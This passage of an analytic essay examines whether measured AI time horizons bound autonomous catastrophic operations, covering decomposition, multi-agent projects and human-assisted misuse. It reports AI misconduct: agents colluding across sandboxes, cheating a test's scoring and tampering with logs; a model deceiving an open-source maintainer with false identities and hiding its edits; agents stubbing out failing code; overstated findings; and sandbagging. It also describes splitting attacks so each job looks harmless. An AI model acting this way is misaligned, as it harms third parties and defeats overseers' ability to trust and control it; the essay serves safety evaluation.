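Some operations might need near-perfect reliability at every stage, so the 99% horizon is relevant. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that horizon is 2 minutes 21 seconds under constant hazard, 36 seconds under the logistic and 18 seconds under the Weibull. The curves can differ more when fitted to the full data. Ord cites Hamilton's finding that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic's.

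Deciding between these values would take a much larger and cleaner collection of short tasks than METR's. METR adds that short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. A two-parameter logistic cannot make up for the missing data. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa recommended that anyone with enough tasks fit a flexible curve that never rises as tasks get longer.

Nguyen and Fithian later fitted such a curve, with the same shape for every system. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than a logistic did, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two curves were nearly identical over the range of the data. METR's tasks extend only to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If it rose more slowly, agents would succeed at very long tasks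 more often than any of the fitted curves predicts.

Low success rates are as hard to measure as high ones. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 independent runs that all fail. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. METR usually does six runs per task, so 50 tasks would be enough for the 1% threshold if the runs were independent. If runs of the same task always had the same outcome, the evaluator would need 299 different tasks, all at least as long as the operation being assessed. METR's current collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faulty tasks would also make the success rate look lower than it is, which is the dangerous direction for an error, because a task that no agent could pass looks the same as one that is too hard for the model.

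## Can a long operation be split into tasks short enough for the model?

An agent that would fail at a 20-hour operation might still complete it through decomposition, which means dividing the work up, checking the parts and putting them together. Companies and governments do this with work that no single employee could finish. Premise 5 of the horizon argument holds that nobody can use decomposition to bring a catastrophic operation within a model's reach.

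### How decomposition works

Decomposition takes five steps:

1. Plan: a person, a program or an agent divides the operation into pieces and states what each piece must deliver.
2. Assign: each piece goes to an agent, along with the information it needs.
3. Check: a test, a reviewer or a comparison decides whether the result is right.
4. Repair: a failed piece goes back for another try, perhaps to a different agent or in smaller parts.
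5. Combine: someone joins the finished pieces and tests the whole, because pieces that work separately can fail together.

Ordinary software can assign the pieces and run repeated attempts, and an agent can do the rest. But planning, checking and combining are tasks with their own lengths. If dividing up an operation takes an expert two months of connected thought, a model with a two-day horizon probably can't do it, even if each piece would take only an hour. Premise 5 can therefore hold for an operation whose pieces are all short, as long as nobody else supplies the plan.

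Splitting also adds work, because each agent has to start by learning what the others have done. A 20-hour operation split into many pieces will usually take more than 20 hours in total.

### What checks are worth

Suppose a scaffold cuts a 20-hour operation into 40 pieces of half an hour each, and the agent completes 80% of such pieces. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about this reliable on half-hour tasks. If every piece has to be right and nothing checks them, the chance that the whole operation succeeds is

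0.8^40 = 0.00013, or about 0.013%

This is much lower than the estimates for one uninterrupted attempt by that model, which ranged from 0.6% to 16% depending on the curve. Splitting the operation without checks doesn't help on either curve. On the logistic curve, it reduces the chance of success from 16% in one piece to 2% in four pieces of five hours and 0.013% in 40 pieces. That calculation treats the pieces as independent, though, and the pieces of an easy operation would probably all be easy. Under constant hazard, the number of pieces makes no difference.

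Now add a perfect check and allow up to five independent tries at each piece. All five tries fail with probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032, so the whole operation succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.00032)^40 = 0.987, or about 99%

The extra cost is small. A piece needs 1.25 tries on average, so the operation takes about 50 attempts instead of 40.

Real checks miss some errors. Let f be the share of wrong results that pass the check, and assume that every correct result passes. Each try has an 80% chance of being correct and a chance r = 0.2(1 − f) of being wrong and rejected. With up to five tries per piece, the chance of ending up with a correct piece is 0.8(1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴), and the operation needs 40 correct pieces.

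| Wrong results that pass the check | Chance that the whole operation succeeds |
|---|---|
| none | 99% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| all | 0.013% |

Pieces that the model can never do are a bigger obstacle. If each piece has a one-in-twenty chance of being impossible for the model, the chance that all 40 are possible is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Retrying a piece can't raise that figure. Only a different plan, a different model or a person could get past an impossible piece. Such pieces may be common, since agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently.

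### Carrying out a plan

The arithmetic also assumes that an agent is as reliable late in an operation as at the start. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs almost no thought. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The researchers supplied the whole plan as the list of words, and in the main experiment nothing checked the totals along the way.

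If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

ln s / ln p

A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on short tasks can therefore multiply by ten the length of the task a model has an even chance of completing.

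The models did worse than this formula suggests. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning beforehand, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Their accuracy per turn dropped as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did well with a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

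Models trained to reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the model's input also helped, and decomposition does this when each piece goes to a fresh agent. But the next step in this task needs only the latest total, and if that total is wrong, a fresh agent will build on it with no way to notice the mistake.

Asking the models to check their own work had mixed results, and some models made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. A majority vote among several answers improved results only slightly. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many more possible actions.

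### A million steps without an error

Voting worked much better in an experiment that split a task as finely as possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves had managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

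The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call.

For each move, a program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and take the worst case, in which all its wrong answers agree. The right answer then wins with probability

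1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and a solution of s moves is free of errors with that probability raised to the power s. If the model is wrong once in a hundred moves, a million moves without voting are hopeless. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a perfect solution is 34%, and with a lead of four it is 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks cost little more per move.

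GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on short answers was about one in a thousand, and a lead of three votes was enough to settle each move. The program also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs of confused reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were much harder than the rest.

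People supplied the plan by putting the strategy into every prompt, although it was the strategy models most often suggest themselves. The checks were agreement between copies of the same model and filters for length and format. The result probably differs from Sinha's because each call here started with a clean context and a very easy task. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one, and these conditions made that more likely.

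Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- A short description of the position contains everything an agent needs, so it doesn't have to know the history.
- The strategy allows only one right move in each position, so a program can compare answers exactly.
- The moves are about equally hard.
- A wrong answer has no effect if it loses the vote.
- Nobody is working against the solver.

Few operations have all these features. Even in the puzzle, voting becomes impractical if the model has to make many moves in each call, because two answers then rarely match in full. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

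The million moves also overstate the task's length in METR's sense, because a skilled person would solve the puzzle by writing a short program, which might take minutes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve it and say they wanted to test reliable execution separately from the ability to find a strategy. In preliminary experiments, they also let agents do the splitting, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or have a suitable split that is too hard to find.

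### Software written by groups of agents

Programming tasks usually have many right answers, so agents need to check their work with tests instead of voting on an exact answer. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

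Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set the goal and specified some of the design. The agents divided up the rest without a leader, and most picked the next most obvious problem. Each agent claimed a job by creating a file with the job's name in a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, and merged its changes with the others'. It then started again with an empty context, relying on notes from earlier sessions.

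Carlini supplied the checks and put most of his effort into them. He collected existing test suites and wrote programs to run them. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic tests to block changes that did this.

The division of labor worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, so each agent could search for different bugs in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately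 but failed together took another technique.

The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

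A larger project followed in May. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to rewrite it. The agents took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the project.

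Sumner made the main decisions in the plan, which were to translate everything at once and to stay as close as possible to the original. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for the other agents. Further agents analyzed how the program managed its memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448.

Several layers of checks followed:

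- Two reviewing agents examined each change. They saw only the new code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves.
- Bun's existing tests, with about a million assertions, compared the behavior of the new version with what the old one was supposed to do. These tests were in a third language, so they worked for both versions.

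The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full test run. Before that, agents had undone each other's work in the shared code, and when functions didn't compile, some agents had replaced them with empty ones. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation.

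In both projects, the agents could check their work against a dependable existing reference. The compiler project had GCC and public test suites, and the Bun project had the original program and its tests. A research project has less to check against. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) had agents spend ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result, with a person attending once a day. A lead agent planned the experiments and handed out the work in 438 sessions. It lost its context 47 times and resumed from written files each time.

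The system checked its work against rules it had fixed before each experiment and used a reviewing agent that had not seen the lead agent's conversations. In 30 reviews, this agent made seven critical findings, including a way to satisfy the automatic scoring without solving the tasks. The system reproduced the published result but referred 25 questions to the person. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, since it covers a single case. It is still relevant to AI R&D automation because it involved planning and judging experiments as well as writing code.

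### Evidence against easy splitting

Neither the Codex scaffold nor one with autocompaction, which shortens an agent's history, lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon. METR suspected that Codex suited a different kind of work, and it had refined the autocompaction scaffold much less than its standard one. The comparison suggests that shortening an agent's history isn't enough to lengthen its horizon, but it does little to test whether splitting up the task would work.

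Groups of agents also fail in ways that a check on each piece might not catch. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the original mistake, which typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

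Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so repeated tries would not have fixed it, although they work well in the arithmetic. But an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agent ignored could have caught many of the errors, and the Bun project relied heavily on such reviewers.

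The study is a limited guide to current agents. It looked only at failed runs, so it can't show how often groups fail. A single instance of Claude annotated each run. For 88 runs, Wang and colleagues could compare Claude's annotation with a human label for the decisive step. In 37 of these, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier, which is possible because a mistake can occur before the step that makes failure certain.

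Splitting should be hardest in operations that depend on long concealment, because checks miss many errors and an agent may get only one try at each piece. The evidence from software is therefore weak against premise 5 for these operations, but much stronger against it for work such as building tools, where an agent can test the result in private.

### Does METR's definition solve the problem?

A defender of the horizon argument can reply that the Bun port was many short tasks rather than one year-long task, so the agents' success is no surprise. Translating 1,448 files with the originals at hand is close to the kind of divisible work that METR doesn't count as one long task.

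The reply is fair, but it moves the difficulty from premise 5 to premise 1, which requires the operation's length to be known. The Linux kernel appeared to be a single task for 16 agents until Carlini found a way to divide it. The division was not trivial and depended on a tool from outside the project. The longest connected piece can therefore get shorter when someone finds a better way to divide the work, even if the model and the goal stay the same.

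To rule out an operation, an evaluator has to consider the best division that anyone, including the agents themselves, might find. METR's definition excludes only the obvious divisions. People know from experience roughly how far they can divide a familiar kind of project, but nobody has that experience with rogue replication or an AI takeover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the software projects, people set the goal and arranged for the agents to cooperate, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment that should have isolated it from the others. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report says the company found on 20 July that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

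For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring worked.

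The agents began cooperating before the attack, and they cooperated on other work too. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent several days jointly researching how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. No person planned this work, but agents could still build on what others had found. Carlini had to arrange that part of decomposition with shared folders and notes.

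The number of agents doesn't show how finely they divided the work. Seven hundred agents could have done 700 different jobs, or many could have repeated the same work, as Carlini's agents did on the kernel. The messages and files average about 58 per agent, which suggests sustained contact but not necessarily distinct roles.

The attack also doesn't prove that agents with short horizons can complete a long operation together. By then, leading models already had horizons beyond the range METR could measure reliably, and it isn't known how many hours the attack would have taken a human expert. A single agent might have been able to do much of it alone, but more slowly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, nevertheless called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

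METR runs each attempt independently, with one model in one scaffold, so its horizons don't measure what a thousand agents can do when they share their findings. That would matter less if developers could reliably keep agents apart. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate from separate sandboxes, although Meyerson and colleagues had suggested that splitting work among narrow, separate agents would make it harder for them to collude. To use a single-agent horizon as a limit on many copies, a developer would have to show that the copies can't communicate, or measure how much more they can do when they communicate.

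## What does the limit exclude once people take part?

The horizon argument is about an agent working alone. If people direct an operation, they can manage the long plan, judge the results and restart failed work, while the model does only short tasks. Sumner did this when he supervised the port of Bun, and attackers can do the same. When they do, a short horizon is weak evidence that the whole operation will fail.

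An operation is autonomous, by contrast, if nobody keeps guiding it or contributing to it, even if a person had the idea. If someone gives an agent a harmful goal and walks away, the agent is working alone, so its time horizon still limits what it can do.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

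The group built software that used Claude to divide each attack into short technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and pass them to other Claude agents. The software kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. Splitting the work also hid its purpose, because each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses.

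| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | almost none | picked the organizations and tricked Claude into taking part |
| Reconnaissance | mapped networks and listed their services | reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code | approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | collected credentials and tested where they worked | reviewed them and authorized access to sensitive systems |
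| Stealing data | searched databases and sorted the contents by value | approved what to take |
| Keeping records | documented the whole attack | apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic counts "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. In one of the full report's two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of a person's time. People account for 3–5% of the time in these examples, which count Claude's running time rather than task length and exclude the work of building the software.

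Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

People made some of the decisions for reasons other than weaknesses in the model. A spy agency would probably want to choose its own targets and approve the theft of data even if its agents never made mistakes. Checking credentials did compensate for a weakness, and building the software may have too. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the software was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but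 said it still needed a human operator.

Nobody tested how far Claude would have got without people, so the campaign doesn't prove that an unaided agent would have failed. The horizon argument implies that it would have. GPT-5, released the month before, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours, far too short for a campaign against dozens of organizations if that work formed one connected task. An unaided agent may well have failed, but people took part in this campaign, and organizations lost data.

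### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders cannot check most of this account. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders use to recognize an attack, and said the techniques were standard. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes similar complaints from other practitioners. It also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

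The 80–90% figure has drawn particular criticism. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the campaign looked like "a hybrid model" under human direction, and that conventional scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in AI, found many details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often people had stepped in.

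The figure also has no clear unit. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Scanning a network generates far more requests than deciding whether to attack it, so the AI's share of the activity can be much larger than its share of the difficult work.

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025, subcommittee chair Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns could run "with little to no human interaction". He left out the human approval steps described in Anthropic's report. Anyone who took his statement literally would think the model operated autonomously for much longer than the evidence supports.

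The exact share of the work that Claude did matters less for premise 5. If people did half of it, Claude was less autonomous than Anthropic believed, but a model with limited autonomy still contributed to a long operation with human help. A very small contribution from Claude would weaken the example more, because the group might have managed just as well with ordinary tools.

Later cases suggest that the method has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one Russian espionage operation, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust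 the instructions for these workflows.

Publicly available software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Someone can therefore do the most labor-intensive human work once, and people who couldn't have done it themselves can copy it. These cases are the most notable ones from Anthropic's own reporting, so they can't show how often such operations succeed. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

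### Novices in a biology laboratory

Human help doesn't always make up for what a model can't do alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

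The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large benefit and with no benefit. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

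Other results favored the models slightly. Participants with access to them succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial pooled the five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

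The novices could do the physical work and had plenty of time, but they often couldn't tell when a model was wrong. On the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents, and the participants who used them requested the right materials no more often than the control group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The GTG-1002 operators, by contrast, could test whether a stolen password worked, and they had enough expertise to build the system. People can help a model complete a task it couldn't do alone only if they can supply whatever it lacks, including a way to catch its errors.

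The trial is weak evidence about current risk. It started in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, but participants had only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attempt would have been harder in those respects.

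### People who help without knowing it

An agent might also get help from people who don't know they are helping it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent other people messages and files to get them,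 or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

Approving a change might take a maintainer a few minutes, but it could have given the agent access that would otherwise require a long technical attack. A deceived person can shorten an operation this way without knowing about the plan. METR's tasks involve no other people, so its horizons don't measure an agent's ability to deceive people into helping.

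The agent wasn't especially good at choosing whom to deceive. It mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet records happened to match, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

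The test conditions also made such behavior more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, although the agent behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 19 actions are not independent signs of a general tendency.

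### How much protection do people provide?

A defender of the horizon argument can reply that people are slow and few, and that they can refuse to help or can report what they see. Each of these limits would make human help less useful to an agent or attacker.

Human slowness is a limited obstacle when people only have to approve finished work. At 2 to 10 minutes of review for every one to four hours of agent work, one person could in principle keep up with more than 20 agents. Klein's estimate of one operator doing the work of about ten people is more modest. He also told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so people may well have slowed the campaign down, but espionage can tolerate such delays. Slow approval is a better safeguard against attacks that must finish before defenders respond.

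A shortage of skilled people also hinders attackers less than it used to, now that they can download much of the software they need. The shortage still matters where every attempt requires trained people and physical equipment, as in a laboratory.

Refusal is the stronger part of the reply, and in AISI's case it worked. A member of the public who suspected malicious code also opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was "narrow, resting on human vigilance". An agent can also approach another person after each refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 5% chance of complying and that the agent never runs out of people to ask. If half of those who don't comply report the agent and so stop it, its chance of eventually finding a helper is about 10%. If only a tenth do, the chance is about 34%.

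Reporting therefore protects more people than refusal alone, provided someone acts on the report. The unauthorized activity in AISI's tests began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July through an alert about Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and then contained it within about an hour.

People also have to recognize harmful work before they can refuse it. GTG-1002 got past Claude's training by giving it pieces of the work that looked harmless, and an agent could do the same to human contractors. This is harder to sustain in a long operation, because helpers have more time to talk to each other and notice the purpose. Deceiving many people for months would also be a long task with connected steps, which should be difficult for an agent with a short time horizon.

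### Autonomous hazards and misuse

GTG-1002 does not refute METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which appeared in the same month and explicitly excluded misuse. The claim that a short-horizon agent cannot sustain rogue replication by itself can still be true whatever people do on their own initiative. But it also requires that the agent can't deceive or hire people to complete the stages it can't complete itself. This condition is plausible for weak agents if a takeover requires months of concealed work, but much less secure if an operation needs only one mistaken approval.

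AI R&D automation is different because skilled people take part from the start. Engineers at an AI company would willingly plan the work and correct the agents, so a model doesn't need a horizon as long as the whole research project. METR's argument against a tenfold acceleration relied on the time people need for review. Klein's estimate for the espionage campaign implies a roughly tenfold reduction in staff, but that reduction may not apply to research, where a wrong conclusion is harder to spot than a password that doesn't work.

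The horizon argument does not cover espionage, extortion or weapons development by people who use models as assistants. It also does not cover a government or company that directs agents in an attempt to seize power, even if the result would be as catastrophic as an autonomous takeover. To rule out these dangers, an evaluator has to compare what people can do with and without the model, as Hong and colleagues did. The comparison would have to include experts and current models, because results from novices using mid-2025 models are weak evidence of what a well-funded team could achieve now.

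## How far can a measured horizon be trusted as an upper limit?

For an agent working without human help, the horizon argument holds only if the agent's real ability doesn't exceed its measured horizon. Overestimating that ability doesn't undermine the argument, since an operation beyond the overestimate is also beyond the agent's real ability. Underestimating it does, and this can happen when an agent fails because of an awkward scaffold, a faulty task, a budget that ran out or a choice to underperform. METR's calculation counts these failures the same as failures from lack of ability.

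### Failures that don't reflect ability

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR collected its main results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, which left little time to find the best scaffold for the model. METR accepted that a different scaffold might give a longer horizon, but thought the difference was unlikely to change its conclusions. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose under METR's new testing software, which suggests that the choice of software can matter a good deal.

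The evidence on token budgets is better. METR recalculated the horizon for smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure, and the gains leveled off well below the full budget of 32 million tokens. The interface METR used took more tokens per action, so that budget allowed fewer actions than it otherwise would have. Still, the nearly flat curve suggests that a larger budget would not have helped this model much in this scaffold. Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's cyber tasks without a token cap suggest that later models may differ.

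Excluding the seven faulty tasks raised the horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the faults did not distort the comparison between the two models. But an upper limit depends on the horizon's absolute length, which the faulty tasks reduced for both models. METR also expected that removing other spurious failures would raise the horizon somewhat further.

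Sandbagging is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how well the model would have done if it had tried. METR searched 81 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, but only 31 came from tests of ability, including 11 from an early version of the model. The other 50 came from scenarios that test whether a model would do things like blackmail someone or evade oversight. An automated monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

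METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and deliberately behave better during the test. This finding concerns behavior more than ability, but a model would need the same awareness to sandbag only during tests. METR was considering more realistic simulations and methods for detecting when a model is reasoning about being tested.

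GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results on METR's tasks agreed with its results on other benchmarks. This is better evidence against sandbagging, because a model that badly underperformed only on METR's tasks would have stood out. The comparison would not reveal slight underperformance, since the top of METR's interval for the model's horizon was nearly five times the bottom, and a horizon that was 30% too short would have looked normal.

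### Running out of long tasks

A test is saturated when its hardest tasks no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. In November 2025, METR did not consider its task collection saturated. Within weeks, it measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the same tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end already exceeded the 20-hour bound that METR had set for OpenAI's models over the following six months. Kwa wrote in his note for METR that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

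The newer collection, which has more long tasks, solved the problem only briefly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and calls the benchmark "nearly saturated". In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that the model's ability was difficult to bound from above because it solved some of the hardest tasks. He quotes David Rein of METR stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

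The upper end of the interval becomes unreliable first because only failures keep the estimated horizon finite. A longer horizon raises the predicted success rate at every task length, so if an agent passed every task, a longer horizon would always fit the results better. For a strong agent, the informative failures are on long tasks. When few of these remain, some of the random resamples used to compute the interval omit most of them and produce very long horizons. The lower end moves much less because it depends on many shorter tasks.

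METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If an agent fails all five, and repeating a task always gives the same result, the 95% upper limit on its success rate at such tasks is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. That is barely low enough to place its 50% horizon below 16 hours. If it passes one, the limit rises to 66%. The fitted curve also uses results from shorter tasks, but they help only if the pattern continues at greater lengths.

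"At least 16 hours" is a lower limit on what Mythos Preview can do, but the horizon argument depends on an upper limit. A test that shows a model is strong can therefore be useless for showing that it is too weak to pose the hazard.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain because most are estimates. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could misjudge the acceleration of 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimated these lengths. The same error would affect a single model's horizon. If tasks that METR rates at 16 hours take people 32, an agent that passes half of them has twice the recorded horizon.

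Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Such tasks are useful for tracking progress, but the collection will soon saturate if the forecast is right.

### How should a cheating run count?

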